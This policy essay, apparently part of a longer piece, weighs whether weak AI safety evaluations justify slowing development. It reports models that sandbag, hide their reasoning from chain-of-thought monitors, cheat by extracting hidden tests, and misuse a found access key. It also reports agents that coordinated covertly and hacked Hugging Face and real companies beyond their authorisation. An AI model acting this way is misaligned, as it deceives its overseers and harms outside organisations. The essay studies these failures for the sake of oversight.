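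OpenAI also tested whether Astra behaves differently when told about a monitor. It first instructed the model to attack the honeypot, and a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. It then repeated the test with a message telling Astra about the monitor. Astra wrote much less reasoning, although nobody had asked it to hide, and some successful attacks involved no written reasoning. The monitor caught substantially fewer of the successful attacks, but a second monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

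A model's actions are less useful for detecting sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, because a deliberate mistake looks just like an honest one. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that checked its reasoning for signs of sandbagging caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag in secret.

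Astra was following instructions in these sandbagging tests, so they show that it can sandbag, but not that it is inclined to. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that it would struggle to conceal misbehaviour that requires long deliberation. But models do sometimes sandbag without being told to. In 2025, Apollo found evidence of strategic underperformance in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model can fake a low score, it is harder to rule out a dangerous capability, even if the model has never done so.

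### Where capability tests run out

METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, encountered a different limit with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Few of its software tasks take 16 hours or more, and it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

Sol also cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it put code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

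| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates run from a day and a half of work to more than six weeks, and the widest interval extends beyond five years. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The outside check therefore relied partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

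OpenAI had a similarly ambiguous result in biology. Astra scored 63.33% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the expert baseline of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised its score to 90%. Partly on this basis, OpenAI applied its stronger biological safeguards. A developer can handle an ambiguous capability result this way, by assuming the worst. METR could have done the same with Sol, but acting on a horizon of over 270 hours would have been very burdensome for OpenAI.

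METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because if OpenAI's monitoring could catch the cheating and the attempts to conceal it, it would probably catch something worse. METR added that a later model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more, because that model might have learned to evade the monitoring. Ten weeks later OpenAI released Astra, which had fewer visible faults and better control over its chain of thought. Fewer visible faults could mean that a model has become more trustworthy or that it has become better at pleasing its testers. Apollo's July 2026 research gives some support to the second explanation, because it found that the reinforcement learning developers use in production makes models more inclined to seek whatever they believe earns a reward. METR thinks that determining which explanation is right requires deep access to a company's internal systems,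 which traditional testing before release does not provide.

### Better tests, inspection and monitoring

One way to keep models from recognising a test is to make it resemble real use. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company. To check its realism, the institute took tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran them through the simulation. Models could not reliably tell these runs from the real ones. But when asked, they could still distinguish UK AISI's alignment evaluations from harmless everyday use, because the tasks were recognisable as tests even though the setting was convincing.

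It may be hard to keep sabotage tests from looking suspicious, because a tester must give the model an opening to sabotage safety research, and such openings are rare in ordinary work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of UK AISI's tests on three Claude models and GPT-5. UK AISI found no sabotage by the Claude models, but it warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

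To seem realistic, a test scenario also has to fit what the model believes. Apollo once built a scenario around the successor to OpenAI's o4-mini, but had to rewrite it because the model being tested would not accept that a system called o4 or o5 could exist. Hobbhahn worries that any method of making tests more realistic might make evaluation awareness less visible without making it less common.

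The most realistic test so far is OpenAI's, which replayed real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, cut each conversation off partway, and had Sol and Astra produce the next step while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions users would not expect and would strongly object to, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. In one case Astra found a secret access key in a running service and used it to read messages, though the user had asked only for help with duplicate notifications. Astra still did better when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had said it thought it was being tested. This is probably the best evidence that Astra's improvement over Sol is real.

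Neither model triggered the monitor's most severe category, behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, 54,218 runs without such behaviour imply a rate below about one in 18,000. Excluding the 9.6% in which Astra voiced awareness raises that limit only to about one in 16,000, so the number of runs is no longer the main weakness. The limit holds only if the monitor would recognise such a plan, and only for ordinary coding at OpenAI, which the company distinguishes from public use. The simulation was also imperfect. When another model was shown a simulated run beside the real one, it picked the simulated run as real 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

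Another remedy is to search the model's activations, the numerical signals that pass through it as it works, for patterns that accompany awareness of a test. Researchers can then suppress those patterns and see whether the model behaves worse. When Anthropic suppressed some of them in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model said less often that it was being tested, and its misaligned behaviour increased, as Hobbhahn recounts. With Opus 4.6, the effects were smaller. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, but little else changed, according to the passage of Anthropic's system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

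The tests may be accurate despite that modest change, because suspicion may be part of how a model recognises a malicious request. If so, the model would be equally suspicious in real use. The technique is also incomplete, since on at least some measures it did little to suppress unvoiced awareness of being tested.

Testers can use a model's internal activations to estimate how often it recognizes a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, an independent summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that this method found awareness in about 29% of test scenarios. When researchers suppressed that awareness, the model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. This is more reassuring than a clean score alone, because the testers tried to remove the main reason to distrust such a score. But the method requires access to the model's internals,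 which outside testers often lack, and confidence that the researchers have found the right patterns.

Finally, a developer can keep monitoring a model after release and find failures that no evaluation anticipated. Real users create far more varied situations than testers do, and these situations are not tests, although a model may still treat them as tests. OpenAI monitors all external use in which Astra operates software tools, and its monitoring system can intervene when it detects severe misalignment.

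Monitoring finds harmful actions only once they have begun. That is acceptable for a leaked password that the company can reset, but much less so for an attack that spreads by itself. OpenAI's monitors also miss some behavior. In deliberate sabotage tests, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest alert, which summons the security team. The first layer of the production monitor caught almost none of the sandbagging on the dangerous-knowledge questions. Monitoring lowers the risk of releasing a model whose tests were inconclusive, but it cannot show beforehand that the release will be safe.

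### From an inconclusive test to a slower industry

This weakens Zuckerberg's premise that a developer can judge its own models. Current tests can find many faults, compare models, and put an upper bound on how often some failures happen in familiar work. They can't show that a very capable model would behave well when it has a real opportunity to do serious harm.

Inconclusive safety tests do not show that the whole industry must slow down, because a developer can withhold its own model while others continue. Someone who thinks safety evaluation does not require a collective slowdown could accept everything Apollo and UK AISI reported about Astra and argue that OpenAI should have waited longer to release it.

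But that reply would require developers to do more than Zuckerberg asks. A company that holds back only models it has found to be unsafe would release a model that recognised every test as a test and passed it. If the company released only models it could show to be safe, it would have to hold back most frontier models until the science improved, and no company did anything like that in 2026.

OpenAI used a standard somewhere in between. It was confident in releasing Astra partly because Astra respected restrictions better than Sol, which customers already had. Showing that one model behaves better than another takes much weaker evidence than proving that it is safe, and refusing to release Astra would have left people using the worse-behaved model. But Astra is also far better at hacking, so it could do more damage with fewer failures. On OpenAI's internal test of breaking out of protective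 software, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and Sol against one.

Perhaps developers won't withhold a model on inconclusive evidence. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) fears that risk assessments will fail to produce strong evidence of danger even when the danger is high, and that developers will then give in to the pressure to continue. Astra's release fits his account but can't establish it, because it is a single case and there are arguments in its defence. Even if he is right, the most direct remedy is to give someone outside the company the power to block a release. That rule would apply to every developer but could still let each one train new models as fast as it liked.

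The argument for a collective slowdown therefore still needs a premise about damage before release, careless rivals or the disadvantages of waiting. Weak tests make each of these problems more worrying, but they aren't evidence that any of them exists.

Each new generation of models may also be harder to test than the last. Astra came about two months after Sol, and its chains of thought were less informative and much easier for the model to control. If this continues, a method that a developer works out for testing one model may not work on the next. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of this kind beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned. One company can keep that promise by itself, but OpenAI hasn't said where the limit is.

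Two models are weak evidence of a trend. OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra controls its reasoning so well and hopes to reverse the change in later models. If the tests fail because of how capable models have become, rather than how quickly they improved, a slowdown would only delay the problem unless researchers used the extra time to build tests that work.

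## Whether more time would produce better evaluation

A slower industry would give evaluators more time between models. But an evaluation can also fall short because the testers have too few people or too little money, because the developer doesn't show them enough of the model, or because nobody knows how to do the test properly, and a slowdown wouldn't directly fix those problems.

### What evaluations are short of

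Apollo Research said its tests of GPT-6 Astra were inconclusive partly because the testing period was short, and more time would have helped with that. The other reason it gave was the model's evaluation awareness, and running the same tests for three months would not make them harder for it to recognise.

Evaluators' access depends more on permission than on time. Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, and OpenAI could have allowed this without slowing its training. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to have a desk, a pass, company computers and permissions like those of the developer's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Under his proposal, they could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because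 it disliked it. Amodei writes that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November, which required no agreement about pace.

Staff are scarce too. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers holds back alignment work, because the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. A slowdown would let the field finish more work before the next model arrives, but hiring more researchers would also do this.

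A science of risk assessment is the hardest thing to develop. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this is because researchers cannot safely put a very capable model where it could do serious harm to see whether it does. They must instead use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or probes of the model's internals, and judge how much these reveal about the behaviour they care about.

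Evaluators must also combine the results of different tests, which is hard because the tests may share blind spots. Suppose each of five tests has a one-in-ten chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. If they all fail together, for instance because the model recognises all of them as tests, the chance stays at one in ten. Evaluators can't learn which figure is closer to the truth by running more tests of the same kind.

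### What can be done in parallel

Some tests need a lot of computing power but little time. By the 3/n rule, a tester needs 30,000 runs without misbehavior to show with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in 10,000 runs. A developer with enough computers can do all 30,000 at once, but each run still takes as long as the task does. Astra needed 29 hours to produce its first working browser attack, and extra computers would not have revealed that success after an hour.

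Human baselines have the same limit. To measure a time horizon, METR needs to know how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. Its highest estimate for Sol was over 270 hours, which is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. A tester could hire fifty people to attempt fifty such tasks at once, but each task would still take nearly seven weeks. Splitting a task among seven people would measure how fast a team works rather than how long one person takes.

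Money is a smaller obstacle. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, one 270-hour attempt would cost about $40,000 and sixty would cost about $2.4 million, which a frontier developer can easily afford.

Evaluators can also collect human baselines before the model exists, though they have to guess how long the tasks will need to be and may guess too low. The shortage of baselines for very long tasks is therefore a better argument for starting early than for slowing everyone down.

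### A trial that outlasted its models

Testers cannot start measuring how much a particular model helps people until participants can use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which tested whether chatbots help beginners with the laboratory work involved in making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

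The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, so they had to find their own methods and choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a modified virus and measuring RNA. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

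The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers afterwards pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly lowered people's chance of success or more than doubled it.

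The trial's result is imprecise largely because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a 90% chance would require more than 400 people in each group. That would take more money and laboratory space but not more time, since the extra people could have worked during the same eight weeks. But Hong and colleagues also suggest giving novices longer to finish, which would require more calendar time.

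The models changed while the study was under way. Participants gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended, so the result describes a mixture of models. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, thirteen days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

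The trial is still useful because it showed that strong scores on biology benchmarks had not turned into large gains in the lab, and it gives later trials a baseline. But a developer deciding whether to release Opus 4.6 could not have used it to determine how much that model helps a novice.

A slower industry would fix only part of this delay. The paper appeared about 34 weeks after the first session, and the laboratory work took eight of them. If more staff had cut everything after the laboratory phase to a tenth, which is optimistic, the result would have come after about 11 weeks. More staff could not have shortened it much further, because cells need time to grow and beginners need time to learn. A developer that wants such a result before release has to wait roughly three months or apply its safeguards as if the result had been bad.

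### What an extra year or two would buy

Amodei's question about any slowdown was always what developers would do with the extra time. He thinks they had no good answer in 2023, and compares studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Amodei would now use the time for "operational excellence", alignment, interpretability and testing, according to The Indian Express. The benefit of an extra year is most predictable for operational excellence, which means running training and security carefully. Infobae reports that he attributes some of Anthropic's own incidents partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments, the artificial settings in which a model practises its tasks. Engineers can find more of these faults by checking more environments, which requires no scientific breakthrough.

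Testing would also benefit fairly predictably from more time. A year is long enough to repeat the laboratory trial with more people and report the results, or to collect many seven-week baselines. The benefit to interpretability is much less certain. Amodei says researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside models, and nobody can say how much larger that fraction would be after another year. He also wants the time for public deliberation about how society should use AI, which better tests would not replace.

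Amodei hopes to reduce the risk greatly in a year or two, whereas Lifland thinks making it very small would take many years. Lifland and his colleagues do not believe researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. They say they have already taken into account the companies' "nebulous" plans to use AI to speed up safety research.

These two positions are partly compatible. A year of better filtering and testing could prevent many accidents with the next few models and still leave the alignment of superintelligence unsolved. But Amodei also wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks very small, and on that point the two men disagree. Neither shows how he arrived at his number of years. *We're not ready*, an earlier essay on pausing, is more candid about the uncertainty. It gives no date for breakthroughs in so young a field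 and concludes that even decades might or might not be enough.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* bases its case on the claim that in some realistic scenarios humanity loses control, or dies out, unless alignment research gets significantly more time. If that is right, a year's delay is worth having if it makes such an outcome less likely, even when nobody can promise that a year will be enough.

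The proposed measures would gain less time than Amodei asks for. In Lifland's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they are all well under a year.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

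Amodei's comparison with bacteria can also be used to argue against him. If the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the models of 2026, then the models of 2026 may be too weak for researchers to learn much about those of 2028. Anyone who believes this has a reason to keep building more capable models.

The history of testing gives some support to the argument that alignment research needs larger models. Apollo first saw a model spontaneously recognise a test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so researchers limited to 2023 models would have had very little evaluation awareness to study. However, one reader commenting on *AI pause will likely backfire* objects to the argument and notes that several others had already called it suspect.

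Even if researchers eventually need stronger models, they don't need them quickly. On a slower schedule, Astra would still have arrived, but researchers would have had more than two months to learn from Sol before evaluating its successor. The need for stronger models is therefore a better argument against a long pause than against pacing. Researchers also still have much to explain about existing models, such as why Astra controls its chain of thought so well, and OpenAI doesn't need a stronger model to investigate that.

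A better reason to want capable models is that they can do some of the research. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that AI researchers could do a huge amount of work testing and improving evaluation methods, including methods for detecting a model that pursues hidden aims. An AI researcher with hidden aims of its own would complicate this. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models could help alignment researchers as much as they help the people building new models. A more detailed experiment was available four months later.

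### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues set up teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, and gave each team one fault to train out of a small open model. There were ten faults:

- agreeing with users who are wrong (sycophancy)
- giving in to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals
- obeying instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs
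- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored
- concealing uncertainty

Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and submitted it for scoring. It kept trying for up to 48 hours. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. It was averaged over three to five benchmarks so that failing to improve on any one of them gave a score of zero. A separate check rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

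Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents did more than learn to pass particular tests.

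The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years of experience in AI safety. On all seven faults they worked on, the best automated method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the people and the agents worked under very different conditions.

| | Human researchers | Automated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 30 ideas across seven faults | roughly 150 scored methods per fault |
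| Time allowed | up to eight hours per person | up to 48 hours, with five agents at once |
| Could revise after seeing a score | no | yes |
| Cost per hour | $150 | about $4 per agent for use of the model |

For this reason, Chen and colleagues say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that taking the best of 150 noisy scores overstates the agents' performance. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's abilities, and a person who had seen that result might well have fixed the method. The most striking figures are for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is the average across human ideas. Claude's best method was only about 20% better than the best human one.

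In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic calls the winning solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The paper instead compares it with published training methods for open models, and finds that Sonnet used a hundred to a thousand times less data. According to the paper, the result covers only these ten faults and does not directly apply to alignment overall. Because Sonnet was optimising the score on Petri, an automated audit of behaviour, Petri could no longer serve as an independent check.

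The agents needed good tests before they could begin, which limits what the experiment shows about pacing. People had chosen and validated the benchmarks, and when the agents trained against only one, the improvement did not carry over to others. The experiment shows that AI can quickly repair faults that evaluators already know how to measure, but it offers much less evidence that AI can discover how to measure the rest. Anthropic's blog version is called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better.

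Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI explain why the remaining work may be harder to hand over to AI. They worry that even an AI with no hidden aims could produce research that looks convincing but is wrong. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AIs doing research may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under evaluation that it is being tested.

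Chen's team caught cheating in 2.4% of its agents' attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Monitoring worked there because the rules were clear and the agents often wrote down what they were doing. Agents may cheat more often on harder work. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks.

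### Could staff and computing power replace a slowdown?

Opponents of pacing could respond that developers should spend more on safety instead, and for much of the work that is the better remedy. More money would pay for larger trials, more human baselines and tens of thousands of extra test runs, and automated researchers make known faults very cheap to fix. None of this requires a rival to slow down. A company that moves its best researchers and many of its chips from capability work to safety work will also slow its own progress somewhat, and may get some of the benefit of pacing that way.

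Extra resources help less when each experiment takes a long time. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. They expect that harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. More computing power lets researchers do these runs in parallel, but if they need the result of each experiment to design the next, twenty three-day experiments will still take two months.

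Capability researchers usually get answers faster than safety researchers, because a benchmark can show immediately whether a new model is better at mathematics or coding. If, for example, AI made capability research five times faster and safety research only twice as fast, safety would fall further behind even while progressing faster than before. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. A developer can counter this by giving safety research more computing power, until long experiments or human judgement limit its pace. After that, the developer has to slow capability research.

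Human judgement may limit evaluation sooner than computing power does. The ten teams of agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than a person could check by repeating the experiments. Bowkis and colleagues point out that as the body of AI research grows, reviewers can also miss more hidden connections, such as a flaw shared by hundreds of results. More automated research could therefore make a company more confident in its assessment without making the assessment more accurate.

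Under one proposed plan, each generation of AI helps people establish that the next is safe. The plan depends on each new model being only slightly more capable than the last, so that the old model and the people working with it can handle the new one's problems. Extra safety staff can make better use of the old model, but the gap in capability depends on how far and how fast the developer pushes the new one.

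## Whether the danger begins only at release

Zuckerberg's claim that a developer can withhold an unsafe model is easy to defend, but withholding it protects the public only if the harm would come from people using it after release. Most products do harm only after release. A car that fails its crash test, for example, hurts nobody while it stays in the factory. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that powerful AI models are different, because merely possessing one, or using it inside the company, can put outsiders at risk.

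Withholding a model from release can fail to prevent harm in three main ways. The model can do damage during training, testing or internal use. Someone can steal it, or steal the methods for building it. Or its developer can use it to build a stronger model that is dangerous. METR also worried that employees might misuse a powerful model in secret, which a test before release would not prevent. This was mostly a forecast when METR wrote it, but in 2026 models did real damage during tests at two companies.

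### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. For many training tasks, it gave the agents no internet access and no way to talk to each other. But on 12 May an agent left a note for others in a shared software store, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

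The company had several chances to notice. One internal team saw some of this behaviour in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' traffic crashed the software store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted its hacking evaluations. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the board or what it meant. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board.

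Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

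The agents were working on ExploitGym, and many of their tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the attack, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers they had to submit, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

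The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

No decision about release could have prevented the attack, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, and the attack began during a test meant to show which safeguards its models needed.

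### Misaligned models or poor containment

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, drew a milder lesson on the podcast ChinaTalk. He isn't surprised that a thousand copies of a very persistent model do strange things when a company removes their safeguards and sets them a very hard task, since a model "told to hack then hacks".

OpenAI's findings partly support him. The company's customers use models behind several layers of protection that were missing from this evaluation. When OpenAI later tested its models with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The company already monitored the chain of thought in many of its training runs, but not in this evaluation. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before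 the agents broke into Hugging Face.

However, nobody had told the agents to hack Hugging Face. Their instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness in one piece of software, and some carried on after writing in their chains of thought that the attack was probably unauthorised. Other agents saw what was happening and refused to take part. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication and complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they kept trying to.

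Better safeguards would probably have prevented the damage. But a hundredfold reduction is less reassuring than it seems, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and a single one started the main message board.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on a scope that excluded the training period, so the account of how the behaviour began relies on OpenAI's own statements. Wijk and colleagues had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to copies of Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

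Anthropic's incidents fit Lambert's reading better. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, the earliest in April, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

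The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and continued. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, talked itself out of the idea and published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems.
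- An internal research model concluded late in its run that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic calls these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, meaning the main fault lay in the test set-up. That seems fair for the research model, but Opus 4.7 is a harder case because it carried on after it no longer held the false belief. Anthropic warns against reading much into the apparent improvement from one model to the next, since these were isolated accidents and not a controlled comparison.

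Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, a failure rate that would look very good in an alignment evaluation. Those six runs still harmed three organisations, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

The third episode occurred at OpenAI on 20 September, after the company had tightened its controls. An agent being trained on a search task had only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network filter, tested it by asking a public chatbot for the capital of France, and then sent the chatbot more questions. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes but the automatic shutdown failed. A person stopped the run about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models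 after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Asking a chatbot for help is trivial compared with the July attack, but the failure to stop the run is serious. In August OpenAI had announced that staff should halt an activity if they could not dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. If this alert counted as severe, the run lasted about five times as long as the rule allowed. OpenAI had also written a safety case for the run, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In it, OpenAI assumed that the agent could not reach the live internet. The training process had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour, but OpenAI still decided not to resume training that model.

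So containment is part of the problem, and a company can improve it without help from rivals. But it is harder than Lambert's remark suggests. METR lists two exercises, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that the companies use to monitor their own agents. Both found new vulnerabilities.

### Stolen models and stolen methods

Someone could steal a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, before the developer releases it, and then run the model without the developer's safeguards. METR points out that stopping work on a trained model does not remove this risk.

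Westover adds that a company can endanger the public without building a dangerous model. If it discovers a better way to train models and someone steals the method, the thief can use it to build a dangerous model. Testing the company's own model cannot detect this danger, since that model may be safe.

Some evidence suggests that theft is likely, but it is incomplete. Westover cites press reports from autumn 2026 of security researchers getting inside Anthropic, and he thinks governments could steal training methods from AI companies. In July, OpenAI's agents showed that the company's research network could not stop a determined attacker that started inside it. None of these cases involved a thief taking a frontier model and doing harm with it.

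Theft is also an awkward argument for a collective slowdown, because the direct remedy is better security, which each company can work on by itself. Westover favours slowing down now while companies secure themselves, but he concedes that it might be better for them to continue until AI can help with the security work and then pause. A slowdown would at least limit how much there is to steal in the meantime.

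One company's security can't protect what its rivals also know, though. If four companies have discovered the same training method, a thief can steal it from the one with the weakest security. This is a reason for common security standards, which companies could adopt without agreeing on how fast to develop models.

### Models that help to build their successors

A developer that withholds a model from the public may still use it internally. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes heavy use of its most capable models in research and engineering. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company estimates that these models make its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

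AI could speed up research enough to cause concern without doubling its pace. If it made research 1.8 times as fast, a company would make nearly 22 months of progress in a year.

The estimate is also Anthropic's own, and such estimates are hard to make. Its previous report, from February, relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found that it did not adequately support the report's conclusion about the risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and noted from its own earlier research that people answer such questions inaccurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

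In August, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes. Its best tests of whether models could do research tasks had saturated, meaning the models scored too high for the tests to measure the limits of their abilities. The tests therefore helped Anthropic less in judging the risk, just as its models were becoming more useful to its researchers.

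Using a model internally can shorten the time before the next model needs testing, and it can pass on faults, for instance if a misaligned model writes training data or code for its successor. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether OpenAI's research model would have contributed to later products in this way, because that was outside their scope.

A developer can limit these risks on its own by restricting how its staff use a new model, as Anthropic did when it delayed one model's full internal deployment. Amodei's point about careless competitors also applies to unreleased models, because a developer cannot restrict how its rivals use theirs.

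### Moving the tests earlier

Someone who holds the separation view can accept all of this and reply that developers should evaluate their models sooner. Testing a model before internal use does not require a competitor to slow down.

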